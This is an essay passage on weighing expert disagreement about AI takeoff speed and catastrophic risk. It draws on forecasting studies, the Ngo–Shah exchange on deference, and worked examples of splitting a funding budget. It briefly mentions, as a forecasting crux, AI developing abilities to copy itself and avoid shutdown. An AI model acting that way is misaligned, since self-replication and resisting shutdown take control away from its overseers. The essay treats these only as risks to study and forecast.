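A follow-up in April and May 2023 removed some of these obstacles. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation) by 2100. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts in the field, and the 11 concerned participants were all experts. Over eight weeks, they read background material, debated online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic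 spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even these small changes overstate the effect of the arguments. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

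The participants also searched for cruxes, events by 2030 that would change their minds about the risk. One of the best was METR or a similar group finding that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of participants, Rosenberg and colleagues expected that learning whether this had happened would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5%. They point out that people who disagree this much are unlikely to have one question that would settle most of their disagreement, because if they had one, they would already disagree less.

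The two groups mostly wanted to know different things. The concerned group's best questions were about AI alignment, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AIs seeking power. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress weren't strong cruxes for either group, which makes it less likely that a few more years of revenue figures and benchmark scores will bring the two sides together.

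Although the project was about catastrophe, much of the disagreement seems to have been about takeoff. Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the median date they gave for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics. Most sceptics apparently expected centuries to pass between AI outperforming humans at nearly all economically useful thinking and AI displacing them as that main force.

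### Weak arguments or different starting points

People can accept the same strong argument and still disagree. Suppose both groups had heard an argument that multiplied their odds of catastrophe by ten. The sceptics would have gone from 0.1% to 1%, and the concerned group from 25% to 77%. The gap between them would have grown from 25 percentage points to 76, although both groups had given the argument the same weight. So persistent disagreement alone doesn't show that the arguments are weak.

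Neither group changed its views much, which could mean that the arguments were weak or that the participants had heard most of them before. The groups understood each other, since each could summarise the other's case well. Rosenberg and colleagues found that they started from different pictures of the world. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Each picture depends on a choice of which past cases AI resembles, much like the choice between the Industrial Revolution and the chimpanzees.

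The groups also differed in how far they trusted theoretical arguments with several steps. Differences in trust at each step compound, so someone who gives each of six independent steps a 90% chance of being right gives the whole argument 53%, while someone who gives each step 60% gives it 5%. The sceptics wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated before they would believe a theory that predicted them, an attitude close to Alexander's learned helplessness. Waiting for a demonstration is sensible if such theories usually fail, but on Yudkowsky's view of takeoff, it might come too late to help.

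Different starting points therefore seem to explain more of the gap than weak arguments do, though the study can't fully separate the two. Its participants were also chosen because they disagreed, so a more typical group might have converged more. An outsider probably won't settle the matter by hearing the arguments again. Her answer will depend heavily on which past cases she thinks AI resembles, and she should be suspicious of any theorist who writes as if his conclusion followed from the arguments alone.

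### What an outsider can check

She can also look at how carefully each theorist reasons. Nobody seems to have scored theorists on habits of argument and compared the scores with their accuracy, so the evidence for the following checks is indirect.

The most straightforward way to judge an argument is to check whether each step follows from the last. An invalid step removes the argument's support for its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. When Yudkowsky finds a gap in Christiano's case for slow takeoff, an outsider should return to what she believed before reading that case rather than conclude that takeoff will be fast. Rosenberg and colleagues list as an open question whether people who trust theoretical arguments forecast more or less accurately.

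A theorist should also be able to state the rival view in a form its supporters would accept. Yudkowsky admitted that he couldn't do this for Christiano's argument that developers could already build AIs able to learn almost anything, but that these would be too slow to be useful. Christiano's essay similarly misstates the rival view by describing fast takeoff as economic growth leaping from 3% to 3,000% a year, whereas Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at about 5% until everyone suddenly died.

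In the 2022 tournament, the people who best predicted other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates of every catastrophic risk. The organisers are testing whether this skill indicates reliable long-range forecasts, but they can't know until more of the questions resolve. In the 2023 project, both groups summarised each other's views well, yet they ended up at 20% and 0.12%. At least one group must be far from the best estimate, so understanding the other side isn't enough to make a forecast reliable.

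A theorist may not have answered the strongest objection because nobody has made it yet. In his corrections to *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel noted that a number of people became more sympathetic to slow takeoff after others published the case for it. The early arguments for fast takeoff had looked stronger partly because few people had criticized them. An outsider can learn more when a theorist ignores a well-known objection for years than when he answers it, because, as Levy warns, a fluent answer may show only that he prepared one.

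Whether a theorist admits errors is the check with the best evidence behind it, but that evidence is indirect. In the Good Judgment Project, people who revised their forecasts more often tended to be more accurate. Changing 60% to 65% after reading the news, however, is much easier than giving up a theory one has defended for years. Admissions are also an ambiguous sign, because a theorist who makes more mistakes has more to admit.

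It matters which errors a theorist admits. In the 2021 discussion, Christiano said that he had wrongly expected Google to compete harder with Nvidia, and that the chip companies he had bought instead of Nvidia had risen 50% while Nvidia rose 70%. Yudkowsky said he had been wrong about 2015 to 2020 because events had gone even further in his direction than he had predicted. His admission implies that he should have trusted his own theory more. Christiano's mistake was at least an ordinary one that cost him money, though it had little to do with takeoff.

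These checks are better for spotting careless theorists than for ranking careful ones. Yudkowsky and Christiano each pass some and do poorly on others. If Yudkowsky's probability of fast takeoff were 95%, an outsider who moved from equal weights to giving Christiano one and a half times Yudkowsky's weight, based on how well he did on the checks, would lower her average from 64% to 58%. She would have no data to show that the unequal weights were better.

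## What the weight should be applied to

Giving Christiano more weight changed the outsider's average because the weight multiplied his probability. She can also use weights to decide whose ideas to investigate or whose advice to follow, and the same theorist may deserve a different weight for each purpose. Suppose a theorist names ten dangers that nobody else has considered, calls each of them 90% likely, and turns out to be right about two. The outsider would do badly if she relied on his probabilities, but if she spent a week investigating each danger, she would find two real ones in ten weeks, which would be well worth the time.

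### Correcting for overconfidence

Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, argued about this in 2022 while discussing Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky. Ngo thought that on big-picture questions deference mainly helps people decide which ideas to take seriously, because there are far too many to examine. Shah replied that this suits researchers, whose job is to come up with new ideas, but people who have to make decisions now need the probabilities. Garfinkel agreed with Shah, saying that people in the field already took AI risk seriously and needed to know whether the risk was 5% or 99%.

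Ngo and Shah both thought Yudkowsky was overconfident. One response is to give him less weight than researchers who are better calibrated but less original. Ngo preferred to correct Yudkowsky's probabilities first and then give him a large weight, because coherent worldviews are rare and Yudkowsky has one. His example was an organisation whose value depends on whether Yudkowsky is right about a few key claims. Yudkowsky gives those claims a 90% chance, and Ngo and everyone else give them 10%. If Yudkowsky gets no special weight, the organisation has roughly a 10% chance of being valuable. If the outsider halves his 90% and gives him 30% of the weight, the chance is

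0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205.

Deferring to Yudkowsky therefore roughly doubles the estimate. Ngo considers a factor of two negligible compared with the other uncertainties in funding AI alignment work, and thinks it should rarely change a decision from no to yes.

The two ways of handling overconfidence are interchangeable for a single probability. An outsider who left Yudkowsky's 90% unchanged but gave him 13% of the weight would also get 0.205. But the choice affects what she reads, because under Ngo's method she would give Yudkowsky's ideas 30% of her attention instead of 13%.

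Halving is also a crude correction, because it would turn an overconfident forecast of 2% into an even more confident 1%. Moving the forecast towards 50% avoids this. If the outsider moves the committed fast-takeoff theorist's forecast halfway to 50%, from 95% to 72.5%, and then gives him and Christiano equal weight, her probability of fast takeoff is 53% instead of 64%.

Shah's examples produced much larger differences. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of AI killing everyone at 99.99%. Work to prevent a pandemic from causing extinction matters only if AI doesn't kill everyone first, so at 99.99% its value falls by a factor of 10,000. Someone who thinks AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone would only halve it, so the two estimates of its value differ by a factor of 5,000. The 99.99% may be an exaggeration. Someone else in the discussion guessed that Yudkowsky's real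 figure was about 95%, which would still cut the work's value to a twentieth.

Ngo and Shah got such different answers partly because they were comparing different things. Shah compared Yudkowsky's conclusion with his own, while Ngo compared two mixtures, both made up mostly of other people's opinions. If an outsider gives the 99.99% risk estimate a weight of 30% and Shah's 50% a weight of 70%, the chance of surviving AI is 0.3 × 0.0001 + 0.7 × 0.5, or about 35%. Pandemic work then loses 30% of the value Shah gave it, whereas full deference to Yudkowsky would remove 99.98%. Giving a theorist 30% of the weight can't remove more than 30% of the value, however certain he is.

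But he can add any amount. In Ngo's example, Yudkowsky's view makes the organisation at most nine times as valuable as Ngo's does, but only because Ngo compared just the chances of success, 90% and 10%, and not the good it would do if it succeeded, which has no such limit. Shah guessed that Yudkowsky thought he could cut the risk of catastrophe by perhaps 10 percentage points if he had more energy and better project management, while the rest of the field, even fully funded, could cut it by only 0.01 points. Ngo doubted that Yudkowsky had ever claimed so much. Shah himself thought helping Yudkowsky was worth a tenth to a hundredth as much as the rest of the field's work.

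Suppose that on Shah's view the rest of the field could cut the risk by 1 percentage point, and helping Yudkowsky would cut it by 0.03. An outsider who gives Yudkowsky's supposed view only 10% of the weight would expect a cut of 1.03 points from helping Yudkowsky and 0.90 from funding everybody else, so even that small weight reverses her priorities. Shah is right that weights can matter enormously when far more is at stake on one view than on another.

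Ngo's stronger objection was that Shah deferred on one question at a time. If the outsider accepts Yudkowsky's view of how dangerous AI is, she should also accept his view of how little most work on it can achieve. Suppose a pandemic programme would cut the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point if AI weren't a threat. If AI has a 99.99% chance of causing extinction, the programme cuts the total risk by only 0.0001 of a point. Funding the rest of AI alignment would be 10,000 times as valuable as the programme if it cut the risk by a full point, but only 100 times as valuable if it cut the risk by 0.01 of a point, the figure Shah attributed to Yudkowsky.

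### Combining advice

Ngo later developed this objection into a general method in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*. By a worldview he means a connected set of beliefs, such as one person's perspective or a scientific school of thought. He proposes working out what to do under each worldview and combining those recommendations, without first merging the beliefs. One way is to imagine a parliament in which each worldview's representatives have votes in proportion to its weight and use them on the decisions they care about most.

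His example is someone deciding whether to apply to MIT. Under one worldview, she would probably get in but regret going, and under the other, she would love it but has almost no chance of getting in. Suppose that attending is worth 100 points if she loves it and 0 if she regrets it, and that the effort of applying subtracts 20 points. Under the first worldview, her chance of admission is 90%, so applying is worth 0.9 × 0 − 20 = −20. Under the second, her chance is 10%, so applying is worth 0.1 × 100 − 20 = −10. She shouldn't apply under either worldview. But if she averages the chances of admission to get 50%, and the values of attending to get 50 points, applying seems to be worth 0.5 × 50 − 20 = +5.

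She went wrong by averaging too early. Averaging the two final values gives −15, which leads to the right advice, so the example doesn't show that probabilities are the wrong thing to combine. The economist Philip Trammell defended ordinary probabilities on similar grounds in another discussion. Someone who sees a corner sticking out of the ground may have found a box of treasure or a boulder, and the treasure would be easier to dig up and worth more. They can allow for this by multiplying the chance that it is treasure by the chance of digging it up if it is, and then by its value.

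Ngo argues that final values often have no common unit. People with one worldview may measure success by public attitudes, while people with another count technical problems solved. A worldview that implies astronomical stakes can also determine the result despite having very little weight. If one project is a million times as valuable as anything else under that worldview, a weight of 0.001% is enough to put that project first. In Ngo's scheme, a worldview with 1% of the weight determines how about 1% of the resources are used, however high the stakes it implies.

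If the outsider is combining advice, a theorist's predictive record matters only as a proxy for how good his advice is. The rule "Don't believe extreme claims" will nearly always be right, but someone who follows it could ignore the one extreme claim that mattered. A theorist who gives a new technology a 90% chance of arriving within a decade, when 50% would have been reasonable, may recommend the same preparations as he would have at 50%. Ngo would therefore give more credit for being roughly right about something other people doubted than for precise calibration, whereas Cooke's weights mainly reward calibration.

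During their exchange, Ngo imagined a version of the futurist Ray Kurzweil who correctly predicts that computing power will drive AI progress but believes that individuals can't affect the future. His forecasts would deserve a lot of weight, but his advice would deserve hardly any. Shah thought the parliament would handle this problem, because someone who doesn't care what anyone does won't use his votes. Ngo replied that this Kurzweil would fully support a policy as soon as he thought it slightly better than the others, though Shah doubted that this would happen often.

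Shah's more practical objection was that past advice is much harder to score than past beliefs. Theorists state many beliefs, but even charities that study their own results struggle to say how much good they have done. Ngo acknowledges part of this problem in his essay. Someone who uses a worldview to get advice about a dozen fields, but enters only one, never learns whether the advice about the others was good. We also can't observe both how the world goes when people prepare for a fast takeoff and how it goes when they prepare for a slow one.

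They also tried to identify which signs of good advice an outsider could use. Ngo rated coherence at about 5 on a scale from 0 to 10 for how well it predicts a person's future impact. Shah rated it at about 2 among the people an outsider might defer to, because nearly all of them are coherent. For takeoff, Shah seems right. Yudkowsky's and Christiano's views are both coherent, so an outsider can't use coherence to choose between them.

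One commenter on Ngo's essay thought the approach went in the wrong direction because it treats each worldview as a single unit, when most worldviews consist of a few claims about how the world works and cover little else. An outsider should extract those claims, the commenter argued. Ngo replied that broad worldviews soon contradict each other when people try this, as Yudkowsky's and Christiano's do about whether alignment can be solved, and that the advice drawn from worldviews may conflict much less than the beliefs in them. The commenter answered that a contradiction is fine. If two claims each hold in many situations but have conflicting implications for AI, at least one of them must fail there, and a person who doesn't know which should say so. By the end they mostly agreed, since Ngo didn't want to force a resolution either.

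The outsider could take two claims from the takeoff dispute, Christiano's that big jumps are rare where many well-funded people are competing, and Yudkowsky's that some systems change abruptly when they cross a threshold. Both are true of many technologies. She can look for actions that make sense either way without first deciding which claim fails for AI. Unlike the parliament, the commenter's method also gives her a list of things to find out, such as how crowded the race to automate AI research is.

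### Ten people who agree with one theorist

The outsider needs to know how many independent opinions she has, whether she combines probabilities or advice. Suppose ten people simply adopt the committed theorist's 95%, so the eleven of them share one opinion. If she averages all eleven estimates with Christiano's one in three, she gets 90%, whereas counting the eleven as one opinion would give her 64%.

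Partial deference is harder to notice. Suppose each of the ten independently estimates one in three, then gives the theorist's estimate half the weight and reports 64%. The average of all eleven reports is 67%, but the average of the eleven independent estimates is only 39%. The theorist should have had one-eleventh of the weight, or 9%, but he got 55% because half of everyone else's share was added to his own.

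It gets worse if the ten keep listening to the group. If each of them repeatedly moves halfway towards the average of all eleven while the theorist stays at 95%, they will be at 87% after 30 rounds, although nobody has learned anything new about takeoff. In *Dangers of deference*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has worked on AI alignment, warns that groups count the same evidence several times like this, and that the problem grows when people choose whom to defer to by how many others already do.

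Something like this may have happened with forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that everyone was treating everyone else's forecast as independent when nearly all of them came from the same ten or so people. He then surveyed 91 users of two forums where people discuss AI risk, and reported the results in *Deference on AI timelines* (2023). Respondents most often said they deferred to themselves or Ajeya Cotra, naming each at least twice as often as anyone else. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, came next.

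Even those five people don't represent five separate opinions. Clarke grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together because their views depend on similar assumptions. The respondents were volunteers who answered questions about dates, not about the speed of takeoff or how much weight they gave each person. But the survey suggests that an outsider who polls a few dozen well-informed people will mostly hear the views of a handful.

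People can prevent double counting by reporting two probabilities, the one they reached on their own and the one they hold after considering other people's opinions. *Independent impression*, an encyclopedia entry on this distinction, credits Gregory Lewis with the names "credence by my lights" for the first and "credence all things considered" for the second. Each of the ten would then report one in three and 64%, and the outsider would average only the first figures. Benson-Tilsen recommends the same practice in *Tools for deferring gracefully* and adds that people should say where they got an idea, so that a listener who hears it from three friends can tell it came from one source.

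The two numbers are hard to separate. As one commenter told Clarke, a person may believe that a technical argument changed her mind when she accepted it mostly because of who made it. Clarke admitted to often doing this. The outsider should probably assume that even a sincere report of someone's own impression partly reflects other people's views.

She also shouldn't dismiss everyone who agrees with a theorist. Trammell argues that it matters how they came to agree. In his example, half the population starts out thinking some event has a one-in-three chance, and the other half 50%. A researcher's study of the question has a 10% chance of justifying a 17-percentage-point increase in anyone's estimate, a 10% chance of justifying an equal decrease, and an 80% chance of showing nothing. The researcher then reports an estimate of 50%.

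A theorist who now says 50% may have started at 33% and found evidence that raised her estimate, or started at 50% and found nothing. The second is eight times as likely. A sceptic at 33% who knows only her final answer should therefore rise by about 2 points, to 35%, but one who also knows that she used to be sceptical should rise to 50%.

So someone who began with Christiano's view and came to believe in fast takeoff after studying the question provides much more evidence than someone who found fast takeoff obvious from the start. An outsider can often learn which of these happened by asking. Trammell also thinks that if a group held its unusual beliefs before doing any research, its members should move towards what outsiders think.

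Deference also affects what people work on. In *The problem of graceful deference*, Benson-Tilsen says he worked on decision theory in 2016 mainly because Yudkowsky did, and wishes he had told people so. He considers Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the danger from advanced AI, but thinks deference to him was one reason the field put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading people not to build such AI. The computer scientist Wei Dai objected that people who were going to spend their careers on the subject could have become experts on these questions first. Benson-Tilsen answered that each question could take a career.

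A commenter on *Dangers of deference* suggests that researchers should mostly defer to others on what is worth investigating but reach their own conclusions about what is true. This fits Ngo's view that Yudkowsky deserves a large weight as a source of ideas. But if a whole field follows this rule with the same person, everyone will investigate the same things, so researchers should also spread their attention across several theorists.

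### Dividing a budget

By the end of the exchange, Shah accepted Ngo's way of combining advice as reasonable but said the weights still mattered. Lowering a worldview's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 takes 20% of the total resources away from it. Ngo thought worldviews could avoid much of the loss by trading, each giving up decisions that matter little to it. Shah replied that money and time matter to all of them, and that whatever one gets, the others can't have.

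Suppose a funder has $10 million to divide between preparing for an abrupt takeoff and preparing for a gradual one. Preparing for an abrupt takeoff might mean funding theoretical safety work that has to succeed without trial and error, while preparing for a gradual one might mean funding experiments on existing AI systems. She gives a fast-takeoff worldview and a slow-takeoff worldview either equal weights or weights of 30% and 70%. Assume at first that each worldview is certain of its own scenario, and that preparing for one scenario does no good in the other. The best division then depends on how much good additional money does.

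| Assumption | Weights 50/50 | Weights 30/70 |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling of spending on a scenario adds the same benefit | $5m abrupt, $5m gradual | $3m abrupt, $7m gradual |
| The same, after $6m for projects both worldviews want | $2m abrupt, $2m gradual | $1.2m abrupt, $2.8m gradual |
| Every dollar adds the same benefit, and abrupt preparation does three times as much good per dollar | $10m abrupt | $10m abrupt |
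| Every dollar adds the same benefit, and abrupt preparation does twice as much good per dollar | $10m abrupt | $10m gradual |

In the first row, the benefit of one more dollar is proportional to a scenario's weight divided by what the funder already spends on it. She should move money until the two ratios are equal, which happens at $3 million and $7 million because 0.3 / 3 = 0.7 / 7. This matches Shah's figure, since $2 million of the $10 million moves from one scenario to the other. But if 30/70 is right and she splits the money evenly, she loses only as much as she would from an 8% budget cut. With returns like these, she shouldn't spend much of the budget on finding better weights.

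Coefficient Giving, a large funder, has used a similar approach, which it calls worldview diversification. It divides its money among several worldviews it considers plausible instead of giving everything to the one it finds most convincing.

The weights matter less when people with different worldviews want some of the same things. In 2025 the *AI 2027* team joined Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI's effects to spread gradually, to write *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk. They agreed that AI companies should be open about their safety measures, independent auditors should test AI systems, governments need more technical expertise, and whistleblowers need stronger protection. If $6 million goes to projects like these, changing the weights moves only $800,000.

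In the last two rows, the funder should put all the money into whichever preparation does more good on average. Moving from 50/50 to 30/70 lowers the value of abrupt preparation relative to gradual preparation by a factor of 7/3, or about 2.3. This change reverses the decision only if a dollar of abrupt preparation does between 1 and 2.3 times as much good in an abrupt takeoff as a dollar of gradual preparation does in a gradual one. Outside that range, the funder doesn't need to settle whether Yudkowsky deserves 30% or 50%.

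The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar point about dates in *Broad timelines* (2026). He thinks a book takes about five years to have an effect, and that AI has a one-in-five chance of transforming the world before then. That chance therefore reduces the book's expected value by 20%. A person's best option is often several times better than the next, so a loss of this size often doesn't change what they should do.

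Some preparation may also help in both scenarios. One commenter on Ord's essay argued that work aimed at AI arriving soon is more useful if AI arrives late than work aimed at a late arrival is if AI arrives soon. Something similar could be true of takeoff. Suppose a dollar of either kind of preparation is worth 1 in the scenario it is meant for, but abrupt preparation is worth 0.5 in a gradual takeoff and gradual preparation is worth nothing in an abrupt one. If the two scenarios are equally likely, a dollar of abrupt preparation is worth 0.75 on average and a dollar of gradual preparation 0.5. If the chance of an abrupt takeoff is 30%, the values are 0.65 and 0.7, so the funder's choice makes little difference.

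Weights matter most when an action that one worldview recommends would do harm if the other is right. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures to control superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI is an ordinary technology. Suppose the funder is deciding whether to campaign for a law of this kind, which would do 10 units of good if takeoff is abrupt and 5 units of harm if it is gradual. The law's expected value is +2.5 units if she gives abrupt takeoff a 50% chance, and −0.5 if she gives it 30%. She can't split a law the way she splits a budget, and Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* has a section on why a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027* is hard to find.

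Real theorists also aren't certain of their own scenarios. Christiano gives fast takeoff a one-in-three chance, so if he controlled part of the budget, he would presumably spend some of it preparing for one. If he and the committed theorist each divided their share according to their own probabilities, $6.4 million would go to preparing for an abrupt takeoff at equal weights. Lowering the committed theorist's weight to 30% would reduce that to $5.2 million, still slightly more than half the budget. The change in weights would therefore move $1.2 million instead of $2 million.
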